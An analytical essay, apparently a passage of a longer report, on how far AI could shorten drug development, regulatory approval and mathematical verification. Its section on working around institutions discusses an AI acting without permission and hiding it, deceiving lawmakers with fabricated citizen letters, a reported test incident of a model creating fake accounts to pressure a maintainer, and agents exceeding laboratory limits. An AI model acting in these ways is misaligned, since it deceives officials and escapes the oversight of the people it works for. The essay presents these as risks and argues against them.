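| Phase II | Are there signs that it works? | 100–300 | 3.6 years | 29% |
| Phase III | Does it work, and what harm does it do? | Hundreds to thousands | 3.3 years | 58% |
| Review | Do the benefits justify the risks? | None | 1.3 years | 91% |

Multiplying the success rates gives about 8%, so roughly eight of every 100 drugs that enter phase I reach the market.

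The averages don't show how much of each phase goes on waiting for patients and how much on treating them. For that, a single drug is more useful. Rentosertib is a treatment for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs and typically kills within two to four years of diagnosis. Its developer used AI to choose the protein that the drug blocks and to design the molecule. In September, Insilico Medicine (2026) announced that the first patient in the phase III trial had received a dose. The company's timetable for the rest, as reported by Proffitt (2026), in *Insilico Medicine Launches Phase III Trial for AI-Developed Drug*, adds up to four years:

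| Step | Months |
|---|---|
| Recruiting 320 patients | 26 |
| Treating the last patient to join | 12 |
| Analysing the results | 1 |
| Preparing the application | 3 |
| Review by the regulator | 6 |

This is an ordinary pace. *Research and development investments for biologics independently developed by US biotechnology startups* found that nine American start-ups took a median of 4.2 years to get from the start of phase III to approval.

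Only the 12 months of treatment depend on how the disease progresses. Recruitment takes more than twice as long. The plan implies that each of the roughly 50 hospitals will find one patient every four months. The drug's previous trial recruited patients at almost the same rate. It treated 71 patients for 12 weeks each, yet 16 months passed between the start of enrolment and the last visit, according to Springer Nature Communities' *Preliminary Phase 2a Readout for a Novel Drug*. At that rate, 150 hospitals could fill the phase III trial in less than nine months. An AI could search medical records for suitable patients and help more hospitals take part.

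The timetable also leaves out the wait before the trial began. The last visit of the previous trial was in August 2024, 25 months before the first phase III dose. Insilico waited that long even though it skipped the larger phase II trial that normally comes next, as Citeline's *Insilico Fast-Tracks First AI-Designed TNIK Inhibitor For IPF* reported. Companies use such gaps to agree a trial design with regulators, manufacture the drug and raise money. Alex Zhavoronkov, who runs Insilico, told reporters that AI greatly speeds up the work that leads to a drug candidate, but "after that, you're moving with the speed of traffic."

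### Do better drugs need shorter trials?

Amodei argued in 2024 that much of the slowness of trials comes from evaluating drugs that barely work. The average cancer drug extends life by a few months and has serious side effects, so researchers need a huge trial to show that it is worth taking.

The statistics support him on the size of trials. A drug's standardised effect is the difference between the average results of the treated and untreated groups, divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much patients vary. A common rule of thumb is:

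patients needed in each group ≈ 16 ÷ (standardised effect)²

This gives a trial an 80% chance of detecting a real effect at the usual 5% significance threshold. The effect is squared because random error shrinks only with the square root of the number of patients, so an effect half as large needs four times as many patients. The next table applies the rule to a trial that recruits 12.3 patients a month, as Insilico plans to, and treats each for a year.

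| Standardised effect | Patients in each group | Months to recruit both groups | Months including treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 (weak) | 400 | 65 | 77 |
| 0.5 (moderate) | 64 | 10 | 22 |
| 0.8 (strong) | 25 | 4 | 16 |

A drug with four times the effect needs a sixteenth as many patients, but its trial takes about a fifth as long, because patients must still be treated for a year.

In 2026 Amodei went further and suggested to Patel that trials of AI-designed drugs might take a year. Teslo, in *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials*, replies that he confuses a trial's chance of success with its speed, and gives osteoporosis as an example. Tests on rats with their ovaries removed predict the human response to bone drugs so well that 84% of phase III osteoporosis trials succeed. But these trials typically enrol 10,000 to 16,000 people for three to five years and cost $500 million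 to $1 billion, because few patients break a bone in any given year. Only two osteoporosis drugs remain in late-stage development.

This is good evidence that confidence in a drug does not shorten its trial, but weaker evidence against Amodei's original claim, which was about how well drugs work. Suppose 5% of patients on the best existing treatment would break a bone during a trial. By the same rule of thumb, a new drug that reduced this to 4% would need almost 7,000 patients in each group, about the size that Teslo describes. A drug that reduced it to 0.5% would need only about 210 in each group, though the trial might still have to run for several years before enough fractures occurred in the group on the existing treatment.

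A higher success rate could also save time across a field. Suppose researchers test three drugs for a disease one at a time, and the first two fail at the end of phase II before the third succeeds. At the average durations, the two failures take almost 12 years in total and the successful drug takes another 10.5. An AI that chose the third drug first would more than halve the wait for a treatment without shortening any of the trials.

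Teslo doubts that AI can choose so well yet, because it has learned mostly from cells and animals. She thinks it needs much more data from small, early trials in people, which take time too. How soon its predictions improve may therefore depend on how quickly companies can run phase I and II trials.

Some drugs are already developed at roughly the speed Amodei has in mind. *Clinical development and marketing application review times for novel orphan-designated drugs* examined drugs for rare conditions approved in the United States from mid-2020 to mid-2023. The median drug took 7.2 years from its first trial to its marketing application, but adagrasib, a lung cancer drug, took 2.9. The FDA approved it provisionally because tumours shrank in 43% of 112 patients, and required a further trial to confirm the benefit. Its development was fast partly because the drug worked well and partly because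 the FDA was willing to act on tumour shrinkage, which can be measured quickly.

### Harms that a strong effect does not reveal

Researchers also have to use trials to find out what harm a drug does, and they need just as many patients for this when the drug works better. If a drug seriously harms one person in 1,000, there is a 5% chance that 3,000 patients will take it without any of them being harmed. Researchers who see no cases among 3,000 patients can therefore be 95% confident that the harm is rarer than one in 1,000. To be equally confident that it is rarer than one in 10,000, they would need to see no cases among 30,000 patients.

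Zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill from the Japanese company Takeda, shows how much the two requirements can differ. In a trial against a rival pill, it completely cleared the skin of 35% of patients, compared with 14% for the rival, according to pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026). About 70 patients in each group would be enough to detect a difference that large, but the company has phase III results from nearly 3,000.

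The extra patients help reveal safety problems. In the drug's main trials, Takeda reported serious adverse events in 3.0% of patients on zasocitinib and in fewer than 1% of those on a placebo, but found no new safety concerns. Serious adverse events include any that put a patient in hospital, whatever the cause. With 70 patients in each group, there would have been about two events on the drug and one or none on the placebo, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Reliably distinguishing a 3% rate from a 1% rate takes almost 800 patients in each group.

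Detecting late harms takes time as well as patients. Doctors began giving pregnant women the hormone diethylstilbestrol in the 1940s. In 1971 researchers linked it to a rare cancer in the women's daughters, who were in their teens and early twenties. Even a trial with a million mothers would not have revealed the link sooner.

Regulators don't try to rule out every such harm before approval. For drugs that people take for years, an international guideline from 1994 recommends testing the drug on about 1,500 people, only 100 of whom need to take it for a year. By the calculation above, if none of those 100 people shows a particular harm, regulators can rule it out only at rates above about 3%. Patients and doctors therefore discover many rare and late harms after a drug goes on sale. A government could leave even more of this learning until after approval, which might be a good choice for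 a very effective drug against a fatal disease. But patients outside trials would then bear more of the risk.

### The COVID-19 vaccines

The COVID-19 vaccines show how quickly trials can go when nearly everything favours speed. Chinese researchers published the genome of the new coronavirus on 11 January 2020. Two days later, Moderna and the US National Institutes of Health had settled on the design of a vaccine. It took another 340 days to reach the public:

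| Step | Dates in 2020 | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Making the first doses and preparing to test them | 13 January – 16 March | 63 |
| Early trials | 16 March – 27 July | 133 |
| Phase III trial, up to the application | 27 July – 30 November | 126 |
| Emergency review | 30 November – 18 December | 18 |

An AI that designed the vaccine instantly would have saved two days.

Moderna enrolled 30,420 people in its phase III trial and gave them two doses four weeks apart. By the main analysis, 196 had fallen ill with COVID-19, 185 in the placebo group and 11 in the vaccine group. Pfizer and BioNTech began a trial of about 43,500 people on the same day as Moderna and received American authorisation a week earlier.

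Amodei is right that an effect this strong is easy to detect. At the infection rate in Moderna's trial, about 1,500 people would probably have been enough to detect it. But the FDA normally expects at least 3,000 people to have received a new vaccine before approval, and a larger trial also reaches the required number of infections sooner. Even Moderna's trial of 30,000 people was too small to reveal a rare heart inflammation that mostly affected young men. Doctors recognised it in 2021, after millions of people had received the vaccines.

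He also thinks that the vaccines arguably should have been approved in about two months instead of nine. The Moderna trial began counting infections 42 days after the first dose, two weeks after the second. On a two-month schedule, that would have left less than three weeks for recruitment, infections and review. Regulators would have had to rely on antibody levels and short-term side effects, before anyone knew whether the vaccine prevented illness. With thousands of people dying every day, that might have been a risk worth taking. People would have received the vaccine sooner, but it would not have been a faster way to find out whether the vaccine worked.

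Some of what made the real trials fast could be repeated. Governments paid for factories before they knew whether the vaccines worked. Companies prepared each trial while the previous one was still running, and regulators read the data as it arrived. Doing the same for ordinary drugs would be expensive, because most of them fail and the money spent on manufacturing would be wasted.

Other conditions were specific to the pandemic. The virus was so widespread that enough volunteers caught it within weeks, and they fell ill within days of infection. Tens of thousands of healthy people were eager to join the trials. Scientists had also spent years studying related coronaviruses, so they already knew which viral protein to target and how to stabilise it. By contrast, researchers running a pulmonary fibrosis trial have to find scarce patients who are already ill and then monitor their lungs for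 a year.

### Drugs that AI helped to discover

Boston Consulting Group counted 75 drugs and vaccines from AI-focused companies that had entered trials, according to Fortune's *The AI drug breakthrough is taking a long time to arrive* (2025). Roland notes that too few have completed phase III to compare their success rate at that stage with that of other drugs. The two most informative drugs are zasocitinib and rentosertib.

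Zasocitinib is closer to approval, and the FDA expects to decide on it in mid-March 2027. Its two main trials had 693 and 1,108 participants. Takeda reported that by week 16, more than half of those on the drug had clear or almost clear skin, and about 30% had completely clear skin. More than 90% of the patients who responded kept the benefit through week 60, according to AJMC (2026), a managed-care journal.

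A decision in March would come more than 15 years after the programme began. The biotechnology company Nimbus Therapeutics and its software partner Schrödinger started searching for molecules in late 2011, according to LifeSciVC's *Takeda Acquires Nimbus' Tyk2 Autoimmune Program* (2022). Nimbus began the larger phase II trial in 2021. About ten of the 15 years had passed by then, and better design tools might have saved several of them. This is a point in favour of the fast forecast, because a slow search for a molecule can take as long as the late trials.

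How much credit AI deserves for discovering zasocitinib depends on what counts as AI. Dermatology Times' *AI-Driven Chemistry* presents the drug's design as AI-driven. But on its website Extrapolations, Schrödinger credits the programme's earlier compounds to physics-based software, which calculates how tightly a molecule binds to its target. The programme began more than a decade before today's AI systems, so its length is weak evidence of how quickly those systems could find a similar drug.

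Rentosertib is a better test of modern AI but has much less evidence behind it. Insilico Medicine reported that in its 12-week trial, patients who took 60 milligrams once a day could forcibly breathe out an average of 98 millilitres more air than before, while those on placebo could breathe out 20 millilitres less. The company designed the trial mainly to test safety and split 71 patients among four groups, so much of the difference could be due to chance. If the phase III trial divides its 320 patients equally between drug and placebo, it should be able to detect an effect of about 0.3 standard deviations.

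Insilico chose the drug's target at the end of 2019 and hopes for approval in September 2030, almost 11 years later. Reaching a molecule ready for preclinical testing took 18 months, which Hebenstreit and colleagues say usually takes five or six years. Without that speed-up, the programme would take about 14 or 15 years. If this step had taken no time at all, the programme would be only 14% shorter than it is now.

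### What regulators changed in 2025 and 2026

Several governments have tried to shorten the parts of this process that they control. In June 2025 the FDA announced that it would give selected companies vouchers for a review in one to two months instead of ten to twelve. That September, China's regulator promised to decide within 30 working days, instead of 60, on applications to test certain innovative drugs. In February 2026 the FDA's leaders said that one large trial, instead of two, would normally be enough for approval. Britain's new trial rules, in force since April 2026, put a single application for ethical and regulatory approval into law. Regulators are also adopting AI. Japan's drug agency, for example, has appointed a chief AI technology officer, according to Roland.

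These changes save different amounts of time. A faster review can take months off a ten-year process. Dropping the second large trial cuts costs and the number of patients needed, but often saves little time, because companies tend to run the two trials at the same time. Takeda, for example, reported the results of both its main zasocitinib trials on the same day.

Measuring an outcome that appears sooner can take years off a trial. At the end of 2025 the FDA accepted bone density as a surrogate for fractures in osteoporosis trials. Bone density changes in most treated patients, whereas few have a fracture, so a trial that measures density can be far smaller. Teslo describes the 12-year effort to get it accepted. She blames scattered data, a lack of funding for work that would benefit every company, and a slow and opaque procedure, not a lack of scientific ability. An AI could have combined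 the data much faster, but only if the companies that owned it had agreed to share it.

The reforms have had no visible effect on total development time yet. Roland reports that industry-wide timelines in 2025 matched the longest of the past decade. But most of the drugs in those figures went through their trials before the reforms, so the figures are not evidence that the reforms have failed.

Older programmes are a better guide to what to expect. *Valuation of Medical Innovation in Orphan Diseases* reports that drugs with accelerated approval, which lets the FDA act on a surrogate endpoint, complete clinical development about three years sooner. In the study of rare-disease drugs that included adagrasib, drugs in two other fast-track programmes took 7.2 years, compared with 8.2 for the rest. The programmes themselves probably save less time than this, because the FDA chooses promising drugs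 for them and many of those drugs would have moved quickly anyway.

Teslo wants the United States to go further and let most early trials start once an ethics committee has approved them, with notice to the FDA instead of a full application. The main benefit would be getting the early human data that she thinks AI needs sooner.

### How much of the time could AI remove?

The table below gives rough estimates based on rentosertib's record. The first column of figures shows the actual or planned time in months. The other two are guesses at how long the same work would take if an AI directed the whole programme and had robots for the laboratory work, first under today's rules and then under reformed ones.

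| Step | Actual or planned | Autonomous AI, same rules | Autonomous AI, reformed rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a target and designing the drug | 18 | 6 | 6 |
| Preclinical tests and phase I | 22 | 14 | 10 |
| Phase II recruitment | 13 | 6 | 4 |
| Phase II treatment | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Gap before phase III | 25 | 3 | 1 |
| Phase III recruitment | 26 | 10 | 6 |
| Phase III treatment | 12 | 12 | 12 |
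| Analysis and application | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Review | 6 | 6 | 2 |
| **Total** | **129** | **61** | **45** |

On these guesses, the AI removes slightly more than half of the total time with the rules unchanged, and reform removes another eighth. If regulators also accepted 12 weeks of lung measurements instead of a year's, and left the longer follow-up until after approval, the total would fall to 36 months. That is still three times the one year Amodei mentioned, though his figure covered only the trials.

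Two-thirds of the time the AI saves under today's rules comes from faster recruitment and a shorter gap between trials. Neither the law nor the disease requires these delays, which supports the view that much of the wait comes from a shortage of organisation and attention. But this is also the least certain part of the estimate, because the gap shrinks to three months only if money and manufacturing are ready, and recruitment speeds up only if more than twice as many hospitals take part. If AI produced ten promising drugs for the disease at once, their trials would need 3,200 patients, many of them from the same clinics. If recruitment stayed as slow as it is now, the total under today's rules would be 84 months, and the AI would save only about a third of the time.

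The balance also depends on the disease. If phase III treatment had to last ten years instead of one, as it might for a drug meant to slow ageing, the programme would take almost 20 years at today's pace. The same AI would reduce that to about 14 years, and reformed rules to just under 13. Trials could be shorter if regulators accepted a surrogate endpoint.

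## Whether AI could lawfully work around slow institutions

The estimates for rentosertib assume that people set the rules and the AI works within them. Supporters of the fast forecast expect a capable AI to find ways past slow institutions as well. That could mean anything from filling in a form well to ignoring the form:

| Route | What more autonomy adds | Who must still agree |
|---|---|---|
| Better applications | Complete documents sooner, with fewer mistakes and less unnecessary work | The regulator, an ethics committee, each hospital and the patients |
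| AI inside agencies | Faster reading and checking | The officials whom the law empowers to decide |
| Moving to a more permissive place | Applications in many countries at once | Authorities and patients there, and regulators wherever the product goes on sale |
| Persuading lawmakers | Better arguments and draft laws, for every side that has the AI | Legislators, and sometimes courts or voters |
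| Acting without permission | The skill to do it and perhaps to hide it | Nobody, because the AI doesn't ask |

### Better applications

An American company typically needs about 26.5 months to go from choosing a drug candidate to dosing the first volunteer, according to IFP's *Why Biotech Companies Go to Australia to Test New Drugs* (2026). The FDA's formal review takes only 30 days of that, after which the trial may go ahead unless the agency objects. The application can run to thousands of pages, but writing it takes only a few weeks once the data exist, so an AI that wrote it in an hour would save only those weeks.

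AI could save much more time by telling the company which work to leave out. Many companies fully validate their laboratory tests before the first trial, although the FDA does not formally require this so early. For a new cell therapy, developing and validating a single potency test can take six months to a year. *Operation TrialBlazer* (2026), the US health department's plan for speeding up early trials, concedes that the FDA has left companies to guess what data they need. The FDA believes companies could save as much as 6 to 12 months by doing only what a first trial requires.

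An AI that had read every guideline would guess what reviewers will accept better than most companies do. But the executives who approve a plan also worry about how a particular team of reviewers will react to anything unusual, and IFP found that reviewers often treat customary but optional practices as requirements. Little about these dealings is public, so an AI outside the agency would have few past decisions to learn from.

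Trials face more delays after the FDA's 30-day review. American ethics committees usually wait for the agency to finish before they start, and each hospital negotiates its own contract with the company. IFP estimates that these two steps add about six months, while HHS says they can add up to 13. AI agents acting for both sides might settle a contract in an afternoon, if the hospital's lawyers allowed it. Australia reduced this delay without AI by requiring all trial sites to use a common contract.

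### AI inside the agencies

Regulators can use AI too. The FDA introduced Elsa, a language model for its own staff, in June 2025. The agency's leaders at the time wanted AI to make a first pass through applications, which can exceed 500,000 pages, according to Fierce Biotech's *FDA aims for 'rapid or instant' drug reviews*. By May 2026, the agency had connected Elsa to a platform that combines 40 sources of application data. In April 2026, the health secretary testified that more than 90% of FDA reviewers were using AI, according to Sidley's *FDA's Elsa at Eleven Months*.

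These figures measure how many people use AI, not whether they decide sooner or better. Early versions of Elsa sometimes invented studies, and the FDA says its experts verify the inputs, the analysis and how staff use the results, according to the law firm Fox Rothschild. These checks are sensible, but they limit how much time Elsa can save. If checking a summary takes a reviewer half as long as writing one, Elsa can at most double the speed of that task.

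Even an instant review would save only 6 of the 129 months in rentosertib's programme, or about 5%. An agency's AI might save more time before the application arrives. HHS reports that companies often wait up to 60 days to meet the FDA about a planned first trial, and that an average of 380 days pass between requesting the meeting and applying. Companies spend much of that time generating data, some of it unnecessary. An official AI that answered questions the same day could prevent some of this work, but only if the agency honoured its answers. Otherwise, a company could not safely skip a six-month test on the AI's advice, because a reviewer might later disagree.

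The agency could also let an AI clear some trials by itself. The 30-day rule already allows a trial to start without explicit approval, so publishing criteria for well-understood types of drug and letting software apply them would be a modest step. Someone would still have to answer for the criteria, as DeBardeleben insists, but not for each trial. This approach would help least with the newest kinds of treatment, because nobody can write good criteria for unfamiliar risks.

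For now the FDA is short of people to make such changes. *The FDA has over 1k open jobs* (Bilodeau, 2026) reported in November that the agency was still recovering from mass staff departures in 2025. The chief AI officer and the commissioner who championed Elsa have both left, which has raised doubts about who is in charge of the agency's AI plans (Bilodeau, 2026, *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?*). *Sara Brenner again tapped to lead FDA as 'acting' commissioner* (Gardner, 2026) reported on 1 December that some analysts expect no permanent head for the rest of President Trump's term. AI could do some of the missing reviewers' work. But if AI-run companies submit many more applications, as Amodei warns, the agency may need that help just to keep its present pace.

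### Places that offer lighter rules

A company that finds one country too slow can run its trial in another. Australia is the best-documented case. A company there can usually start a first trial by notifying the national regulator after an ethics committee has reviewed the science and the ethics. According to HHS, trials can begin within 70 days of the final trial plan. IFP estimates that it takes about 19 months to get from choosing a candidate to the first dose, 7.5 months less than in the United States. Lighter manufacturing requirements account for most of the difference.

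Companies have responded by running more phase I trials in Australia. Industry sponsored 246 there in 2024, up from 79 in 2015 (Site Solutions Summit, 2026). North American biotechnology companies now sponsor 42% of the country's phase I cancer trials, IFP reports.

The estimate of the time saved is less reliable than these counts because IFP, a think tank that wants the United States to adopt similar rules, based it partly on interviews with executives and investors. IFP also notes that Australia has run more than 18,000 trials since 2006 with no evidence of a difference in safety. That is reassuring, but serious harm is so rare in early trials that a modest difference would be hard to detect.

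Australia still requires permission, but made it faster by moving most of the decision from the regulator to a committee. The 7.5 months would be about 6% of a programme as long as rentosertib's, and the later, larger trials would still have to follow.

China competes on a larger scale. By HHS's count, its share of the world's phase I trials overtook the United States' share in 2021. Karim Mikhail, a senior official, writes in FDA's *America Must Address Early Clinical Development* (2026) that phase I trials that can take up to two years in the United States take nine months in China. This compares a long American trial with what sounds like a typical Chinese one, so the usual gap is probably smaller. China also lets individual researchers start trials of some advanced treatments, such as cell and gene therapies, under more flexible rules, though HHS says this somewhat reduces oversight and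 quality.

Montana has gone much further by letting companies sell drugs that have passed only preliminary tests, in as few as ten healthy people. A company pays $12,500 to apply to a review board. If the board approves, the company sets its own price and sells the drug through licensed clinics. In *Montana's plan to become an experimental medical hub just pushed forward*, Hamzelou (2026) expected the first clinic to open around the end of 2026. Most American "right to try" laws cover only dying patients with no other options. Montana's law is much broader, which led the law firm Goodwin (2026) to ask whether a regulatory pathway parallel to the FDA's is emerging.

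The Montana route could bring drugs to patients years earlier, but it might not show any sooner whether they work. Someone who has paid for a treatment is unlikely to accept a placebo, and without a comparison group it is hard to tell a modest benefit from the normal course of a disease. The result could resemble the American market before 1962, when many drugs on sale didn't work. Researchers might still be able to detect a dramatic cure or a common side effect from good clinic records.

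An autonomous AI could compare the rules of fifty countries and prepare applications for the best five in a day. That would help small companies that can't afford specialists, but most of the time saved would come from the faster countries' rules, which human-run companies can use too. A permissive country also has a limited number of patients. Companies can find volunteers in Australia much more easily for a small first trial than for phase III. And the FDA accepts data from a foreign trial only if an independent ethics committee has reviewed it, so a country with no such review would be of little use to anyone who wants to sell the drug in America.

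Competition may matter more for its effect on the countries that lose trials. HHS presents Operation TrialBlazer as a response to Australia and China. It includes a pilot in which outside institutions, such as academic medical centres, help companies prepare their applications while the FDA reviews each piece as it arrives and keeps the final decision. The FDA began accepting applications for the pilot on 15 September 2026, and in November its acting commissioner reported significant interest but no results, according to RAPS's *Acting FDA commissioner touts strong interest in early-stage trial pilot*.

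This is good evidence that pressure from abroad can lead a slow institution to ease its rules, but the process can take a long time. Australia introduced its notification scheme in 1991, and even the response to China came five years after China took the lead in phase I trials. If an AI moved hundreds of trials abroad in a single year, governments might respond faster, but they could restrict the use of foreign data instead of easing their own rules.

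### Persuading lawmakers

An AI could also argue for better rules. The AI Futures Project sees no reason to think that the most persuasive people alive have reached the limit of persuasion. It argues that someone who had met only the people of one village could not have predicted anyone as persuasive as Steve Jobs or Ronald Reagan.

AI may also lawfully influence policy without trying to persuade anyone. The Project cites a survey in which 51% of government employees said they used AI daily or several times a week. It also notes that several chatbots, when asked how to set tariffs, recommended the formula behind President Trump's 2025 tariffs. This example is only suggestive, because the government denied that AI had produced the policy. But officials who ask an AI to draft a rule are likely to keep much of what it writes, and they will probably ask more often as the drafts improve.

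But persuading people is only part of changing a law. In a later essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan note that both sides of the debate over AI support transparency, auditing and legal protection for safety research, yet the federal government had still not taken concrete action on them. They blame the accumulation of veto points, the stages at which somebody can block a decision. An AI would have to win over the people at every stage, including some who would lose from the change and could use AI to defend their position.

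A legal change takes time even when it has few opponents. The Montana Legislature's *SB 535* (2025) took effect immediately, but Montana DPHHS (2026), the state's health department, did not publish the rules for the clinics until July 2026. AI could probably have drafted those rules in a day, but public notice, comments and the department's own deliberation would still have taken weeks or months unless the legislature had shortened those steps too.

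An AI could persuade officials fastest by misleading them, for example by leaving out the risks of shorter trials or writing thousands of letters from citizens who don't exist. But officials who agree because they were deceived have not really consented, and they might trust the next proposal less if they found out. An honest AI would tell lawmakers about the patients a faster process might harm, which would make its lobbying less effective.

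### The dilemma of the law-abiding AI

Amodei assumes that an aligned AI, one whose aims match what people want, would not want to break laws or harm people to get past an obstacle. He adds that if the AI is not aligned, the discussion returns to the risks of AI.

Anyone who promises that autonomy will overcome institutions therefore faces a dilemma. An AI that respects law and consent has to wait wherever the law or the people concerned are slow. Without that respect it might go faster, but it is dangerous, so its makers can't honestly offer the speed as a benefit. This danger has already appeared in a test. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) describes how, in July, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer of a real software project.

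In medicine, breaking the rules would often save no time. A secret trial might show an AI that a drug worked, but regulators would reject the data and hospitals would have good reason to refuse the drug. The incentive to break the rules is greater in research that needs little outside approval. An agent could, for example, book an instrument under someone else's name or run an experiment that the laboratory's owner had ruled out, and the result might still be valid.

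Jimenez, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery*, want agents that start physical experiments to have explicit limits on what they may do, a record of their actions, and points at which a person must approve the next step. They consider instructions in ordinary language inadequate because agents have already acted outside their intended limits. Each approval takes time, but they also argue that good rules can make a technology usable on a large scale, as traffic codes and driving licences did for cars. A laboratory director who trusts the limits may let an agent work all night instead of watching every run.

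The dilemma applies to what AI companies can promise, but it does not settle what will happen. Someone could consistently predict that a lawless AI would do science very quickly and consider that a disaster. The dilemma also does not settle how slow the law will be. Supporters of the fast forecast can reply that a law-abiding AI may still argue for new laws and take its work to any country that welcomes it.

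One willing country might be enough for some discoveries. If it let an AI run a hundred unusual but lawful trials, researchers everywhere could read the results, even if their own governments had forbidden such trials. This weakens the claim that a slow regulator in Washington or London can hold back medicine everywhere. But the host country would have to accept the risks on behalf of its own patients, and other countries might still demand their own evidence before using the treatment. Governments can also cooperate to stop countries from hosting such trials, as they do with money laundering and nuclear materials.

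### How institutions react to more capable AI

Anyone forecasting that AI will get past institutions also has to consider how institutions might respond. In 2026, many proposals were for new limits on AI. In a July open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei proposed giving the government power to block risky training. He also wanted companies to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. That wait would add an institutional delay to AI research, which needs very little permission today and has had the fewest such delays of any field.

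Members of Congress have made three major AI proposals, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The draft SAFE AI Act would let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow, though most of its measures would take 18 months to start. None is law. Kevin Hassett, a White House economic adviser, has suggested that future AI systems might need a safety evaluation before release "like an FDA drug", according to the law firm Hogan Lovells.

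David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, dismissed Amodei's November plan as "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain, as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). Public opinion is closer to the supporters of limits. In an AP-NORC poll, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (October 2026), 64% of American adults, including majorities of both parties, said AI was developing too fast, and 8% said too slowly.

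Growing autonomy is probably one cause of this reaction, because several of the proposals target AI that helps build more AI. Kapoor and Narayanan expect the pressure to increase if governments rely on keeping dangerous capabilities out of the wrong hands. They argue that rivals can match the leading models within months, so each restriction would soon need a stricter one to support it. They oppose that approach and would rather strengthen the systems that AI might be used to attack.

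Their own examples show that rules can also loosen. The US government once restricted exports of encryption software and criminally investigated a programmer who had released some. Court rulings and executive action later undid the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. Dynamite had the opposite effect, because the terrorist attacks that followed its invention helped to expand government surveillance. Two examples can't establish a pattern, but they suggest that rules depend on what people do with a technology as well as on how powerful it is. A few cures that plainly came from autonomous laboratories might build support for faster trials, while one serious accident could lead to new permit requirements for laboratories that now need almost no permits.

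All of this is indirect evidence about science, because the bills and the pacing proposals concern the development of AI, not experiments on cells or patients. In the same year that American politicians proposed new controls on AI, the US health department was trying to make early drug trials easier to start. A government could make companies wait before training a more capable AI and still let drugs designed by existing AIs enter trials sooner. The AP-NORC poll asked about the speed of AI in general, and a person who thinks AI is developing too fast may still want a cancer drug as soon as possible.

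## Whether results must wait for people to check and use them

Mathematics needs no laboratories, patients or permits, so any remaining delay in the field must have another cause. Mathematical discovery itself has become very fast. OpenAI began training the model behind its October 2026 release on 28 August, and by 21 September the model had resolved more than 100 long-standing problems, according to OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*.

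### Hundreds of theorems in a day

OpenAI published its 722 manuscripts on 6 October. *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the model fully solved 63% of the 372 problems and solved special cases of another 27%. It therefore fully solved about one in 17 of the roughly 4,000 problems it attempted.

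One 199-page manuscript proves a weak form of the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns how prime numbers are spaced. In it, the model ruled out a quarter of the region where exceptions to the hypothesis could lie. The mathematician Tim Santens wrote in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) that he had thought such a result "complete science fiction".

New records have also been appearing in the degree–diameter problem, where the aim is to build the largest network in which each point has a limited number of links and can reach every other point in a limited number of steps. With a limit of three links and two steps, the maximum is ten points. For most larger cases nobody knows the maximum, so a public table lists the largest network found so far for each of 126 combinations of these limits. DeBardeleben counts 192 new records between January and 7 October 2026, spread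 over 80 of the combinations, so 112 of them beat a record from earlier the same year. He warns that the log of older records is incomplete and that the timing does not prove AI caused the surge. A computer can check a proposed network by counting its links and steps, so nobody has to understand how a record network was found before trying to beat it.

### How Lean shortened refereeing

A long proof is much harder to check than a network. In 1998 Thomas Hales submitted a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres. Twelve referees spent about four years on it and could say only that they were 99% certain it was correct. Hales then led a project to write the proof in a form that computers could check, and the project finished in 2014.

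Lean does the same kind of checking. A person or an AI writes the definitions, the theorem and every step of the proof in Lean's language, and a small program called the kernel tests whether each step follows by fixed rules. Readers still have to check that the formal theorem expresses the intended claim, but they don't have to follow the proof. For the result on the Riemann hypothesis, they have to read nine lines, which use a standard definition.

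AI can now write the formal version, which used to be the slow part. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* describes how a model formalised all ten results the company announced in August. In October, a model proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about waves, and a Lean version was ready the next day, according to OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. In these cases, more cognitive autonomy has removed a delay that could once last years, much as the fast forecast predicts.

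Most of the October manuscripts had not reached that stage when they came out. According to Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026), OpenAI withdrew three because of a sign error and had formalised the main results of 300 of the remaining 719 (about 42%). Another 14 needed repairs, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for mathematics at this level. They noted on 10 October that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal theorems matched the original problems. This matters because Lean would accept a correct proof of the wrong theorem, such as one whose definitions accidentally cover only an easy case.

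### Understanding takes longer

Mathematicians usually want to know why a theorem is true, but they can seldom learn that from a Lean certificate. Henry Wilton, who cared about at least 13 of the problems in the October release, told Proofs and Prompts that it would take months to check and digest the proofs.

AGMAI, an independent advisory group of mathematicians, recommends in *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) that AI companies do more of this work themselves by formalising proofs where possible, crediting earlier papers for their ideas, and using their models to produce readable versions. The group also wants companies to pay for efforts to understand the results, but not to direct those efforts. OpenAI promised in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* to fund workshops and conferences for this purpose. By late October the company was calling its manuscripts "raw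 research data" and asking outside experts to organise groups to study them.

Mathematicians are also reconsidering what they reward. At a Harvard summit that month, 32 of them agreed that turning a verified AI proof into readable mathematics is an important contribution in itself, according to Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026). They want less emphasis on proving a result first, especially where AI could have produced the argument with little effort.

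AI can build on new results before people have checked or used them. Another October manuscript settles whether an algorithm can decide which polynomial equations have solutions in fractions. Its proof relies on two other new results from the same release, which no mathematician had confirmed when the manuscript came out.

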